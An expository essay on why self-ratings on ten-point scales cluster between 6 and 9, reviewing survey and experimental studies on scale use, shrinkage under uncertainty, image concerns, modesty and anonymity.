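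Choosing a scale seemed to help people use it. People were about two to three times as likely to switch into the ordinary group as out of it, whichever scale they had started with. Kutscher and Eid conclude that people handle a scale better when it suits them. But everyone used the assigned scale first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Even the ordinary users who chose the eleven-point scale distinguished only about seven levels.

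The same participants had also rated their job satisfaction, which the 2020 paper analyses. In those ratings, the model did find a non-extreme group, alongside an extreme group and an ordinary one. The extreme group was about the same size on all three scales, but inappropriate use was more common on the eleven-point scale, so the increase must have come mainly from people avoiding the ends. Some people therefore do avoid the ends, and long scales seem to encourage it. But this does not seem to be purely a fixed habit, because the same people did not show it as clearly when they rated the rest of their lives.

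### Where more people choose 10 than 9

Surveys of happiness provide some of the best evidence against a universal reluctance to choose the ends of a scale. Brulé and Veenhoven (2016), in *The '10 Excess' Phenomenon in Responses to Survey Questions on Happiness*, examined 1,367 surveys from around the world, most of them about satisfaction with life. More people chose 10 than 9 in 55% of the surveys that used a scale from 1 to 10, and in 37% of those that used 0 to 10.

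In the most recent 1–10 surveys from 90 countries, more people chose 10 than 9 in all ten Latin American countries and all ten Middle Eastern ones. The same was true in 8 of the 11 African countries and 17 of the 40 European ones, but not in the United States or Canada. In Jordan, 30% of people chose 10 and 9% chose 9. In Austria, 27% chose 10 and 18% chose 9.

People also use the bottom of the scale when life is going badly. In Algeria, 13% chose 1, the lowest option, and 6% chose 2. In Armenia, 14% chose 1 and 11% chose 2.

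In countries where nines outnumber tens, people aren't necessarily avoiding the top of the scale. In Australia, 32% chose 8, 13% chose 9 and 8% chose 10. If most people are fairly satisfied and few are ecstatic, the share choosing each score will fall towards the top even if nobody avoids it.

Brulé and Veenhoven tried several explanations for the extra tens. Stronger wording at the ends made no difference in the one comparison they could make. Tens outnumbered nines in 36% of European surveys whether the top label was "satisfied" or "very satisfied". The ratio of tens to nines was somewhat higher in countries with more unequal incomes, but the correlation was only 0.28. The ratio correlated about as weakly, at 0.27, with how satisfied students in each country thought a person should ideally be. In Europe, tens outnumbered nines in 25% of surveys about life satisfaction and 10% of surveys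 about happiness. They suggest that people find it easier to say how they feel than to judge how close their life is to the best possible one.

### Are some cultures readier to use the ends?

Brulé and Veenhoven conclude that culture is part of the explanation. They cite studies in which Hispanic students at an American university gave more extreme answers than their Anglo-Saxon classmates, Chinese students gave fewer than white students, and Arab Israelis gave more than Jewish Israelis. They found that countries with many tens for life satisfaction also tended to have many tens for freedom of choice, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two ratios.

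That correlation could reflect a habit of choosing 10, but people who feel free also tend to be more satisfied with their lives. The two questions are too closely related to show that the habit applies regardless of topic.

Brulé and Veenhoven also compared average happiness with four measures of national conditions, including purchasing power and government effectiveness. These measures explained 69% of the differences in average happiness between countries, and 74% after the researchers cut the excess tens to the proportion usual elsewhere. They take this improvement as a sign that some of the tens were measurement error. But if Latin Americans really are happier than their countries' economies and governments would predict, lowering their scores would also improve the fit while making the data less accurate.

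A fixed national habit also doesn't explain why results vary so much within a country. In Argentina, tens outnumbered nines in all 11 surveys with a 1–10 scale but in only one of the five with a 0–10 scale. In Brazil in 1998, tens outnumbered nines by 5 to 1 in the Northeast but by only 1.6 to 1 in Rio de Janeiro.

The comparisons between ethnic groups are somewhat more convincing, because the people compared live in the same country or study at the same university. But the groups may also differ in the attitudes and experiences they are rating. Asking people in several countries to rate their own height would be a better test, because researchers could measure them to see which differences were real.

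## Could a narrow range be an honest response to uncertainty?

People can't measure their patience as they can their height, so they may be unsure how to rate it. Someone who is unsure has a good reason to avoid extreme answers, because few people are at the extremes and a number nearer the average is less likely to be badly wrong. Moving an uncertain estimate towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage, reduces the expected squared error. Shrinkage could narrow the range of self-ratings even if everyone answered honestly and was willing to choose a 0 or a 10.

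### Why the best guess is closer to the average

Falk and colleagues give the idea a precise form. True levels follow a bell curve around a population mean, *m*. When people think about themselves they get a signal, *x*, which is their true level plus a random error. They know about the error, so they report

*r = (m + τx) / (1 + τ)*

The precision of self-knowledge, τ (tau), is the variance of true levels divided by the variance of the error. The answer is a weighted average of the population mean *m*, which has a weight of 1, and the person's signal, which has a weight of τ. If *m* is 5 and τ is 0.5, the signal gets 0.5 out of a total weight of 1.5, or one third. Someone with a signal of 8 therefore answers 6, a third of the way from 5 to 8.

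Someone who gets a signal of 8 can honestly rate themselves lower, because signals of 8 are more often too high than too low. A signal of 8 can come from someone at level 6 who happened to remember their successes, or from someone at level 10 who happened to remember their failures, and more people are at 6 than at 10. In this example, people who get a signal of 8 have an average true level of 6.

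The weight in the formula minimizes the expected squared error. Suppose a person gives the signal a weight of *w* and the mean a weight of 1 − *w*. The answer then includes a share *w* of the signal's error, which adds *w*² times the error variance to the expected squared error. It also omits a share 1 − *w* of the person's real distance from the mean, which adds (1 − *w*)² times the variance of true levels. Raising *w* increases the first term and reduces the second, and their sum is smallest when *w* = τ / (1 + τ).

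If true levels have a standard deviation of 2, their variance is 4, and with τ at 0.5 the error variance is 8. The options then compare like this:

| Weight on the signal | Answer to a signal of 8 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8.0 |

Taking the signal at face value gives twice the average squared error of ignoring it and always answering 5. With bell curves, the answer that minimises the average squared error also minimises the average size of the error.

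Researchers who study perception and movement use the same rule. *Body-part specificity for learning of multiple prior distributions in human coincidence timing*, for example, expresses the rule in terms of variances to predict how people time their responses to a target. Shrinkage could also explain contraction bias, the drift of judgements towards the middle of a range.

### From 0 to 10, or from 5.3 to 8.7

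Errors in the signal cancel out across many people at the same true level, so their average answer is (5 + 0.5 × level) / 1.5. That gives 3.3 for people at level 0 and 6.7 for people at level 10. This range is about as narrow as the usual cluster from six to nine, but too low. If everyone also adds two points, for whatever reason, the averages run from about 5.3 to 8.7, close to the usual cluster.

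This line describes averages, and people at the same level still give different answers because their signals differ. The table shows the share of people whose answers would round to a number from 6 to 9 if true levels have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| | Everyone knows their exact level | Everyone shrinks, with τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No points added | 39% | 33% |
| Two points added | 67% | 89% |

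The two extra points account for most of the cluster between 6 and 9. Shrinkage alone slightly reduces the share in that range, because it draws people back to 5. Combined with the extra points, it lowers the share answering 10 from 11% to under 2%, and the share answering 5 or less from 23% to 10%. Among the Germans who rated their success in life from 0 to 10, 60% answered between 6 and 9, so a bell curve and an upward shift could produce a cluster that size without any shrinkage.

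People who knew their levels perfectly could also produce the line from 5.3 to 8.7, if they raised their rating by only a third of a point for each one-point rise in level. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that 36% of people meant the steps between numbers to be exactly equal, and roughly another third departed from equal steps only slightly. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because someone can use equal steps and still fit their whole range of beliefs between 5 and 9.

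### Paying people to count dots

Testing the model requires knowing the true levels, which rules out traits like patience, so Falk and colleagues used pictures of dots. Each participant saw 60 images (15 dot counts, each shown four times) and after each image chose one of eleven size categories. The categories ran from 0 (50–68 dots) to 10 (132–150 dots), and the most common counts were around 100, in category 5.

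The researchers randomly assigned people to see each image either for 7.5 seconds in dark grey or for half a second in a light grey that was harder to see. After exclusions, there were 153 people in the long condition and 144 in the short one. One randomly chosen image determined each person's bonus, which was €10 minus 10 cents times the square of the error in categories. An error of two categories cost 40 cents, and an error of seven €4.90. The bonus rewarded the kind of guess that the formula describes.

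People overestimated low counts and underestimated high ones, especially after the short display. For each extra category in the image, the average answer rose by about 0.51 categories after the long display and 0.32 after the short one. These slopes are implied by the paper's regressions, which predict the true category from the answer. The true count explained 35% of the variation in answers after the long display and 15% after the short one.

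An earlier laboratory version with 199 people used stick figures whose heights followed the distribution among German men. A cat or an elephant stood beside each figure for scale. The pull towards the average was even stronger in this version, and it was again strongest after the short display.

It was still weaker than it should have been. In the model, the slope that minimises squared error equals the share of variation that the truth explains, so the published figures allow a comparison.

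| Task | Display | Actual slope | Best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 7.5 seconds | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Dots | 0.5 seconds | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Stick figures | 7.5 seconds | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Stick figures | 0.5 seconds | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The same problem shows up when we start from the answers. If people make honest best guesses, the images they place in category 8 should have an average true category of 8. After the short display, the fitted average was about 6.4, so participants would have earned more by moving their answers further towards the middle. Falk and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated how much they had seen. Careless clicks or a lasting tendency to see too many or too few dots would have a similar effect.

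For the cluster in self-ratings, the spread of the answers matters more than the slope. The standard deviation of the answers was about 85% of that of the true counts after the long display and 84% after the short one. For ideal guesses, it would have been 59% and 39%. The short display flattened the averages but scattered individual answers more widely around them, so the overall spread hardly changed. With the stick figures, the spread narrowed from 85% to 70%. Uncertainty can therefore narrow the range of numbers people choose, but here it narrowed the range much less than ideal guessing would have.

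The design also can't show whether answers moved towards the average or towards the centre of the scale, because the most common count was in the middle. A pull towards the centre would vary with display time if people clicked in the middle when unsure, though not if they had a fixed preference for the centre. Putting the most common count in category 7 would separate a pull towards the average from a pull towards the centre.

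Participants also had help that people rating themselves don't get. The instructions showed how common each count was, and participants took a quiz on the best answer to give if they had missed an image altogether. The experiment is good evidence that people can move their guesses toward the average when they know it and have money at stake, but weaker evidence that they do so when rating their own patience in a survey.

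Other work on perception is consistent with this. In *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, Xiang, Graeber and colleagues (2021) derived predictions about how confidence should relate to the pull towards the centre. Across several data sets, they found that confidence strongly predicted the size of the pull, including when they varied how noisy the information was. They add that this kind of model may not be the only explanation.

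### Are people that unsure of themselves?

A τ of 0.5 means the errors in people's impressions of themselves have twice the variance of the true differences between people. Whether that is realistic depends on the quality being rated.

Falk and colleagues estimated τ for about 730 German adults from repeated answers to a personality questionnaire, and the median was about 12. At that level, the signal gets 92% of the weight, and true levels from 0 to 10 give average answers from 0.4 to 9.6. Uncertainty would then explain almost none of the cluster. But the estimate is based on how consistent people's answers are, and someone who has wrongly believed for years that they are patient will also answer consistently. Consistent errors like this raise the estimate, so the real τ could be well below 12.

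People are fairly sure of themselves straight after a short quiz. From the hard quizzes to the easy ones, the estimates of Moore and Healy's students rose by almost 0.9 points for each extra point scored, which corresponds to a τ of about 7. (This compares quizzes rather than people, so it is only a rough guide.)

Course grades seem to be harder to judge. In *The Illusion of Knowing in College*, students estimated their final test grade after taking the test. Their overestimates shrank by about 0.7 points for each extra point they scored, so their estimates rose by only about 0.3 points, close to the one third in the worked example. The weaker students were also less confident in their estimates, which fits with their relying more on a general expectation. However, luck in the test may partly explain why estimates rose so much less than scores. If luck raises some students' scores and lowers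 others', even students who know their ability perfectly will seem to misjudge their results.

People may also be uncertain because they haven't tried to work out the answer. In the working-paper version of their study, Falk and colleagues attribute imprecise answers to inattention, lack of engagement and limited self-knowledge. Their model gives the same answers if people choose how hard to think and get a more precise signal when they think harder. A person who barely searches their memory and then gives a cautious answer is being honest about a vague impression, but they could have formed a clearer one. The researchers excluded the ten participants who gave the same answer to all 60 dot images. Those participants might have seen nothing useful in the images, or they might not have bothered to look.

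### Where the extra two points could come from

Shrinkage lowers high estimates and raises low ones without changing the average. It therefore can't explain why self-ratings centre on 7 rather than 5, unless people are shrinking their estimates towards too high a value.

Respondents might overrate the average person. Suppose everyone believes the average is 8 when it is really 5. With τ at 0.5, the average answer becomes (8 + 0.5 × level) / 1.5, which again runs from 5.3 to 8.7, without adding two points afterwards. But the group's average answer would be 7, so people would typically rate themselves below their own estimate of the average. That can't be true of the American drivers, most of whom placed themselves in the upper half.

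A flattering view of oneself fits the drivers better. If people think that others average 5 but start by expecting an 8 for themselves, the line is the same and most people also claim to be above average. *Seeing what you want to see* argues that people do have exaggerated expectations that their own actions will succeed.

Expectations can also be too low. *Low self-esteem and the formation of global self-performance estimates in emerging adulthood* compared 57 young adults, drawn from the top and bottom tenths of a self-esteem distribution, on simple perceptual tasks. The two groups performed about equally well, but the low self-esteem group rated their performance lower. They may have started from a lower expectation, or they may have remembered their mistakes better or used the rating scale more modestly.

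It is much harder to get the two points from flattering signals. The signal has only a third of the weight, so every signal would have to be six points too high. A person at level 5 would need an impression of 11, which is above the top of the scale.

If a flattering expectation causes the upward shift, the shift should shrink as people learn more about themselves. An expectation that is three points too high raises the average answer by 3 / (1 + τ), which is two points when τ is 0.5 but only 0.75 when τ is 3. Moore and Healy note that people who start out expecting too much should overestimate themselves more after a hard quiz and less after an easy one. After their medium quizzes, the students' average error was 0.01 points, so there was no sign of a general upward shift when people had good information and a reason to be accurate.

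If people rate themselves higher because of what the numbers mean to them, the effect should not fade as they come to know themselves better. Someone who thinks of 7 as "good enough" will go on using it that way. In the German ladder experiment, for example, changing the numbers on the card raised people's ratings, which uncertainty about oneself can't explain.

### People who misjudge how well they know themselves

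The people described so far know how much to trust their impressions. Falk and colleagues also consider people who don't. These people use the same formula, but with the τ they believe they have instead of their real one.

Suppose some people have a τ of 0.5 but think it is 2. They give their signal two thirds of the weight instead of one third, so their average answers run from 1.7 to 8.3 as true levels go from 0 to 10. Their expected squared error is 4, so they would do just as well by always answering 5. People who have a τ of 2 but think it is 0.5 know themselves much better, yet their average answers run only from 3.3 to 6.7.

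The slope of the average answers therefore depends on how well people think they know themselves, not on how well they actually do. A group with poor self-knowledge but high confidence in it will use a wide range of numbers. It is also hard to blame overconfidence for the whole cluster, because although people who overrate their abilities give higher answers, overrating their self-knowledge spreads those answers out.

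People seem to have some sense of how far to trust themselves. In the dot experiment, those whose answers tracked the true counts more closely also had steeper slopes, with a correlation of 0.73. But someone who clicked at random whenever they missed an image would score low on both measures, so part of this correlation may not reflect self-knowledge. In the survey, the estimated τ correlated at only 0.27 with people's ratings of how reliable their answers were. Those ratings were more closely related to how much effort and attention people said they had given, so they may be a poor measure of self-knowledge.

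Assuming that each person has a single level of self-knowledge is a simplification. A review described in the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026) concluded that self-knowledge is not a general skill and changes with the context. The estimates of τ are partly consistent with this. They correlated at 0.62 between two sessions a week apart, but at only 0.40 to 0.44 between personality questions and questions about risk or generosity. A person could have good reason to shrink their rating for courage, which they have seldom had to show, while giving a confident 9 for punctuality.

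A single number can't show whether a 6 means "I'm a 6" or "I have no idea". *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) tested a survey format in which people answer with a range instead. Their ranges were consistently wider when the researchers hid information from them and when the cases they were judging really varied more. In a self-rating, someone unsure of their courage could answer "4 to 9". If unsure people shrink their ratings toward the average they have in mind, those with the widest ranges should also have the midpoints closest to that average.

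## How does the wish to look good, or modest, change a self-rating?

Someone who thinks their courage could be anything from 4 to 9 still has to give one number, and may care what others think of it. A high number can win approval, but it can also sound boastful or be proved wrong in public. These concerns could produce a cluster below the top of the scale, even among people who know themselves well and are willing to use the whole scale.

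In the model of Falk and colleagues, the wish for approval pulls answers towards the number people most approve of, which need not be 10. Suppose that number is 8, because a 9 or a 10 sounds conceited. If people give the average of their honest answer and 8, someone whose honest answer is 4 says 6, and someone whose honest answer is 10 says 9. Honest answers from 4 to 10 are then reported as 6 to 9.

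The wish to look good, or modest, can explain the clustering only if people change their ratings to win approval and a rating below 10 wins the most approval. There is good evidence that people change their ratings, but much less about which rating wins the most approval.

### Claiming success in front of an audience

Ewers and Zimmermann (2012), in *Image and Misreporting*, gave 143 people in Bonn, mostly students, a general-knowledge quiz with 20 multiple-choice questions. Without learning their scores, participants said whether they had done better or worse than the average of 95 other people who took the quiz. They earned €5 if they were right. The 95 people averaged 14.3 correct answers, and the participants averaged 14.4.

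A third of the participants just entered their answer into a computer. Another third knew that they would then stand up, say their name and report their answer to everyone in the room. The rest knew that they would do the same, and that the experimenter would then announce whether they were right. The table gives the percentage who said they had beaten the average.

| Quiz score | Private | Read aloud | Read aloud, then checked |
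|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48 | 68 | 56 |
| Below 13 | 27 | 57 | 10 |
| 13 to 15 | 50 | 70 | 54 |
| Above 15 | 69 | 72 | 93 |

The share claiming success rose by 20 percentage points with an audience, and more than doubled among the lowest scorers. The evidence for the overall rise is only moderately strong, because its statistical significance depends on the test used (p = 0.06 in the simplest one). The figures for each range of scores are even less certain, because each is based on about 16 people on average.

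Ewers and Zimmermann's model explains why the low scorers would exaggerate most. It gives each person a payoff with two parts:

*payoff = prize if correct + α × β × the score the audience expects of them*

Here α is how much the person cares about their image, and β is how much the situation makes image matter, so β is larger with an audience. People who beat the average say so, because the truth earns them both the prize and a better image. Everyone else has to choose between the prize for telling the truth and the better image from claiming success. They claim success if their α is above the threshold at which the better image is worth as much as the prize.

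The audience in this model knows that some people exaggerate. Suppose half of a group beat the average, with a mean score of 17, and the other half have a mean of 11. If everyone is honest, claiming success raises the score the audience expects from 11 to 17. If a third of the low scorers also claim success, they make up a quarter of those claiming it, so the audience expects only 15.5. A false claim then improves someone's image by 4.5 questions instead of 6, so fewer people find it worth losing €5. A larger β lowers the threshold and leads to more false claims.

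When participants read their answers aloud, 56% thought the others had overstated their performance, compared with 26% when answers were private. Yet when asked whom they would hire if they ran a firm, nobody in the group that read answers aloud chose a person who reported doing worse than average.

The model leaves out that exaggerating also costs less for people who are unsure of themselves. Someone who thinks they have a 40% chance of having beaten the average can expect to earn €2 by saying they did and €3 by saying they didn't, so the flattering answer costs them €1 on average rather than €5. An ordinary survey pays nothing for accuracy, so the flattering answer costs no money there.

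### When the audience learns the truth

The model can also describe modesty. If people admire humility more than skill, β becomes negative, and some people who beat the average say they didn't. The public check was meant to detect this. Once everyone has heard the truth, a claim can no longer make anyone look cleverer, so a wish to seem modest should push claims below the private level.

The check made no clear difference overall. With it, 56% claimed success, compared with 48% in private, a difference that could easily be chance. The lowest scorers claimed success less often with the check, and the highest scorers claimed it more often. Ewers and Zimmermann suggest that low scorers wanted to look modest and high scorers wanted to look confident. Alternatively, people may have wanted to avoid the room hearing that they were wrong. Either way, the people with the best grounds for a high claim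 became more willing to make one, whereas modesty could explain the missing nines and tens only if these people held back.

In *Do Women Have More Shame than Men?*, Ludwig and Thoma (2014) looked for shame about overestimating oneself in an experiment where nobody had to stand up. Participants in Munich spent seven and a half minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers. Then 100 of them guessed how they would rank against 21 people from an earlier session, from 1 (best) to 22 (worst). An exactly correct guess paid €12.50.

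An anonymous observer saw every guess on a screen. For half of participants, the observer also saw the true rank, and so could tell who had overrated themselves. Since participants always learned their own true rank and the payment never changed, Ludwig and Thoma attribute any difference between the two conditions to shame in front of the observer.

| | Average guessed rank | Best guess given their scores | Standard deviation of guesses |
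|---|---|---|---|
| Women, true rank hidden | 7.8 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| Women, true rank shown | 10.3 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| Men, true rank hidden | 6.8 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Men, true rank shown | 6.4 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

Women ranked themselves about two and a half places lower when the observer would see the truth. Men's rankings hardly changed and, if anything, rose slightly. Converted to a scale from 0 to 10, the women's average falls from 6.8 to 5.6, while the men's rises from 7.2 to 7.4.

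Some of the women seem to have known they were being cautious. Before anyone learned their rank, the researchers asked participants whether their guess was more likely to be too high or too low. When the observer would not see the true rank, 77% of women expected to have done worse than they had guessed, compared with 50% when the observer would see it.

In every group, most people (between 63% and 80%) still guessed a better rank than their score justified, including the women whose true rank the observer would see. The prospect of exposure therefore reduced the exaggeration but did not make people so modest that they claimed less than they had achieved.

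In a questionnaire afterwards, almost 90% of participants said that society disapproves of people who overestimate themselves, and only about 20% said the same of people who underestimate themselves. This could explain why people would rather err on the low side, but not why only the women did so, because men and women gave similar answers. Ludwig and Thoma suggest that overconfidence may damage a woman's reputation more than a man's because people don't expect it of her. Most participants whose true rank would stay hidden expected women to underrate themselves and men to overrate themselves, but both sexes in that condition overrated themselves by a little over four places.

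A later version of the study, *Do women have more shame than men?* (2017), reports that the effect on women also appears in a task with competitive incentives, but disappears when the observer sees performance only imperfectly. Most surveys don't check self-ratings at all, so fear of exposure should have even less effect there.

### A larger experiment with different results

Alamaa (2025), in *The Social Aspects of Job Competitions*, recruited 576 people in Bologna to do a similar task, and another 192 as observers. The participants spent four minutes translating numbers into letters, and then guessed their rank in a group of up to 18 by spreading 19 tokens over the possible ranks, with more on one rank than on any other. They earned money according to their score and how many tokens they had put on their true rank.

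The observer always learned each participant's true rank. Alamaa varied whether the observer also saw the participant's main guess, and whether participants learned their own true rank. This made four groups, and everyone knew the arrangement before guessing.

In the group where participants wouldn't learn their rank and the observer couldn't compare it with their guess, men ranked themselves 4.7 on average and women 6.1, although they did about equally well on the task. When only the observer could compare the two, the average guess was 1.6 places lower, which removed about half of the group's overrating, with no clear difference between men and women. When participants would learn their own rank but the observer wouldn't see their guess, the average was only 0.3 places lower, which could be chance. So being checked by an observer seems to affect self-ratings more than expecting to learn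 your own rank.

But when both happened, the average guess was only 0.8 places lower. Shame alone makes this hard to explain, because people who will learn of their own mistake should have at least as much to be ashamed of as people who won't. The result also weakens the agreement with Ludwig and Thoma, whose participants always learned their true rank. In the closest comparison from Alamaa's data, between the two groups that learned their true rank, being observed lowered the average guess by about half a place, which is again small enough to be chance.

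The finding that exposure affects only women now looks less secure. Alamaa had about 70 men and 70 women in each condition, compared with about 25 of each in Munich, and found no sign that men and women reacted differently to exposure. In Bonn, men seemed to respond more than women to the audience, though the difference wasn't significant. Alamaa also describes an experiment by Haeckl in which observers saw people's claims but not their performance. Women raised their claims in that experiment, while men didn't.

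Lower claims weren't always more accurate. Among men, the share who put any tokens on their true rank rose from about 36% to 52% when only the observer could compare their guess with the truth, although this rise could just about be chance. Among women, the share stayed at about a third. The women had started out less overconfident, so a similar reduction led more of them to underrate themselves.

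### Can an audience change what people believe?

Alamaa's tokens also hint at what people thought privately. The whole range of ranks that people backed was lower when an observer saw their main guess. The best rank they backed was about 0.8 places lower than in the group without exposure, and the worst was about 1.2 places lower. The observer saw only the rank with the most tokens, so someone who was merely hiding their confidence could have made a modest main guess and backed better ranks with the remaining tokens.

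Alamaa takes this as a sign that exposure changed people's confidence and not just the answer they presented. But people may instead have chosen a cautious main guess and then spread their remaining tokens around it for convenience.

There is better evidence that the wish to impress can raise people's private beliefs about their own performance. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave people a difficult mental task, then told half of them they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. These people became more confident than the rest, even when they stated their beliefs privately. Greater confidence then made them more persuasive face to face.

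These results suggest that concern for their image can change what people believe about themselves before they pick a number. Someone who expects to be judged on their driving may convince themselves that they are an 8 and then sincerely answer 8. Letting them answer in private would not undo that belief.

### How people judge those who claim too much

The Munich participants said that society dislikes overestimation. *Is Underconfidence Favored over Overconfidence?* (Thoma, 2013) tested whether people act on this dislike. Thoma ranked participants from 1 to 8 on a test of visual puzzles and paired people who had the same rank. Each person guessed their own rank. A judge learned only how far each guess was from the true rank, so the judge couldn't favour the modest person for being more able.

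In one version, 40 judges decided which member of a pair should get €5. When one had overstated their rank by one place and the other had understated theirs by one, 65% of judges rewarded the one who had understated it. When both were wrong by two places, 87.5% did. But at least 90% preferred someone who was exactly right to someone who was one place out in either direction.

In another version, 32 judges bet on which of the two would do better on a second test. Again, most backed the person who had claimed too little: 62.5% did so when the claims were off by one rank, and 75% when they were off by two. The 62.5% result could be due to chance. Judges often said they expected the modest person to try harder, but modest and boastful people were equally likely to win.

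When others will learn a person's true level, they approve most of an accurate claim, and a claim that is too low is safer than one that is too high. Someone whose true level is 10 would then do best to claim 10 or perhaps 9, and someone at 4 would do best to claim 4 or perhaps 3. Wanting this approval moves people's ratings towards their true levels, so it would not cluster them between 6 and 9.

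When others won't learn the truth, people seem to feel pressure to rate themselves higher, as they did in Bonn when they read out their answers and nobody checked them. But they could only say "better" or "worse", so the experiment can't show whether they would have admired an 8 more than a 10.

Uncertainty could make people who are near the top more cautious. Alamaa's model includes a penalty for being seen to claim too much and another for being seen to claim too little, each of which grows with the square of the error. Suppose someone thinks that their true level is equally likely to be 8, 9 or 10. If the two penalties are equally severe, the safest answer is 9. If claiming too much is five times as bad, the safest answer is 8:

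| Answer | If the truth is 8 | If it is 9 | If it is 10 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The same caution would lead someone who is unsure whether they are a 3, a 4 or a 5 to choose 3. Fear of exposure can therefore explain why uncertain people avoid 10, but not why people avoid the low numbers.

### Do job applicants choose the extremes?

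Job applicants have a strong reason to look good, but not all of them choose the highest number for everything. In interviews that König and two colleagues published in 2012, some applicants said they avoided the middle of a scale because it might suggest mediocrity. Others preferred the middle because extreme answers might make them look stubborn.

In *Applicants' Strategic Use of Extreme or Midpoint Responses When Faking Personality Tests*, König, Mura and Schmidt asked 327 students in Germany to imagine applying for a trainee job and then rate their agreement with 40 statements on a five-point scale. For some students, the advertised job required a "strong character with distinctive traits". For others, it required a harmonious and well-balanced character. The researchers chose statements that were neither flattering nor unflattering, such as "I like to draw cartoons", so that any change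 in extreme answers would not simply reflect a wish to claim good qualities.

Those who had read about a strong character chose an endpoint for an average of 10.75 of the 40 statements, compared with 9.15 for the others. They also chose the midpoint slightly less often, 9.99 times against 11.00. The effects are small, but the versions of the advertisement differed by only a few words. The groups' average ratings didn't differ significantly, so a researcher who looked only for inflated averages would have missed this kind of faking.

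The experiment shows that people's ideas about what an employer wants can push their ratings either towards the ends of the scale or away from them. People may therefore use or avoid the endpoints partly as a strategy for the occasion, and not just out of lasting habit. Because all of the students answered as applicants, the experiment doesn't show whether applying for a job makes people's ratings more extreme than their honest answers would be.

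Applicants don't always choose the highest answer for more flattering statements. When the psychologists Kuncel and Tellegen told people to present themselves as favourably as possible, they chose "agree" over "strongly agree" for some qualities. Some associated the stronger answer with bad behaviour, and some worried about how others would see it. In *Not too little, but not too much* (2012), participants rated how desirable each possible answer would be for applicants to four kinds of job. Desirability didn't always rise evenly with the level of the trait, and for some statements the pattern depended on the job.

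This is the most direct evidence that the answer people approve of most can fall below the top of a scale. But it concerns personality, where a trait can be excessive. An employer might worry that someone who strongly agrees that they are careful will never finish anything. It is harder to be too good at mental arithmetic, so a person who avoids giving themselves a 10 for it would need another reason, such as a fear of sounding arrogant.

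### Does modesty keep people off 9 and 10?

The audience experiments show that the wish to look good or modest can change how people assess themselves, even when accuracy is rewarded. They don't show that modesty causes the shortage of nines and tens, because participants gave yes-or-no answers or ranks, and the researchers mostly compared averages. An average can fall because people at the top hold back or because people in the middle stop exaggerating.

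In two experiments, fear of exposure made people more cautious but did not narrow the range of their answers. In Ludwig and Thoma's experiment, answers became more spread out for both women and men, although with about 25 people in each group this could be chance. In the second round of Alamaa's experiment, the standard deviation of the main guesses was 4.3 places without any exposure and 4.4 when only the observer could compare the guess with the truth.

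Modesty also can't be the only reason people choose sevens and eights, since those ratings were popular for pictures too, and a fair number of Kutscher and Eid's participants gave themselves a 10.

Modesty could still affect self-ratings when nobody is watching, if people learn to be modest where it matters and carry the habit into surveys. Thoma suggests something like this to explain why people might hold back even when they have nothing to gain. This is plausible, but it makes the modesty explanation harder to test, because a habit that persists without an audience is hard to distinguish from any other reluctance to use high numbers.

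In a better experiment, researchers would measure people's skill, then ask them to rate it out of ten, telling a random half that someone would see their answers. If people whose true level is 9 or 10 choose those numbers more often when nobody will see, modesty is making some of them rate themselves lower. To test whether an 8 earns more approval than a 10, the researchers could also show judges the same person's test result with a self-rating of 7, 8, 9 or 10 beside it, and ask how much they liked and trusted that person.

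## Does anonymity make self-reports more accurate?

Researchers who worry that people rate themselves for an audience often promise that nobody will know who gave which answer. If answers are fully anonymous, even the researchers can't connect them to a person, whereas if they are confidential, the researchers can but promise not to tell anyone. People are accountable if they expect to have to explain or defend their answers.

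Anonymity makes self-reports more accurate only if it brings people's answers closer to a record of the truth. The claim that anonymity makes people more honest can mean this, but it can also mean that more of them admit to something embarrassing or that they describe themselves in less flattering terms.

Suppose 40 out of 100 students have cheated in an exam. When they have to give their names, 10 of the cheats admit it and everyone else denies it, so 70 answers are true. When they answer anonymously, 28 cheats admit it, but 22 of the honest students also say yes, because they are joking or have misread the question. Admissions rise from 10 to 50, but the number of true answers falls from 70 to 66.

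Anonymous answers can be less flattering and also less accurate. If a driver whose true level is 9 answers 9 on a signed form and 7 on an anonymous one, anonymity has added two points of error.

### Answering on a computer

People may feel they have more privacy when typing answers into a computer than when writing them on a form that someone will collect. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 comparisons from 48 samples, covering 125,672 people. Each comparison was between the share of people who admitted to a behavior, such as using drugs or shoplifting, when answering on a computer and the share who admitted to it on paper.

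On average, admissions were 1.19 times as common on a computer as on paper. If 10% of people admit to something on paper, then about 12% admit to it on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. The ratios of 1.14 for delinquency and 1.07 for abuse and attempted suicide could each be due to chance. The difference was larger for more sensitive behaviour. Gnambs and Kaspar measured sensitivity by comparing how many people skipped a question with how many answered yes.

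All of these surveys were anonymous, on paper as well as on computer. Gnambs and Kaspar left out studies that could identify people, partly because earlier research suggested that computers make a difference only when answers are anonymous. Their result is therefore about the extra privacy people feel when they answer an already anonymous survey on a computer. It is also based on what people admitted, and some of the extra admissions could be false. But people seem to hide such behaviour even in anonymous surveys. Gnambs and Kaspar cite research in which surveys put smoking rates up to 9 percentage points lower than biological tests did, so for smoking at least, more admissions probably mean more true answers.

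Their later review, *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, compares computer and paper versions of scales that are more like self-ratings. These measure personality, symptoms of mental illness, and the tendency to give flattering answers. Overall, the answers barely differed (an effect size of 0.01), and supervision made no difference. Although people admit to slightly more drug use on a computer, they don't seem to describe their personality any less favourably.

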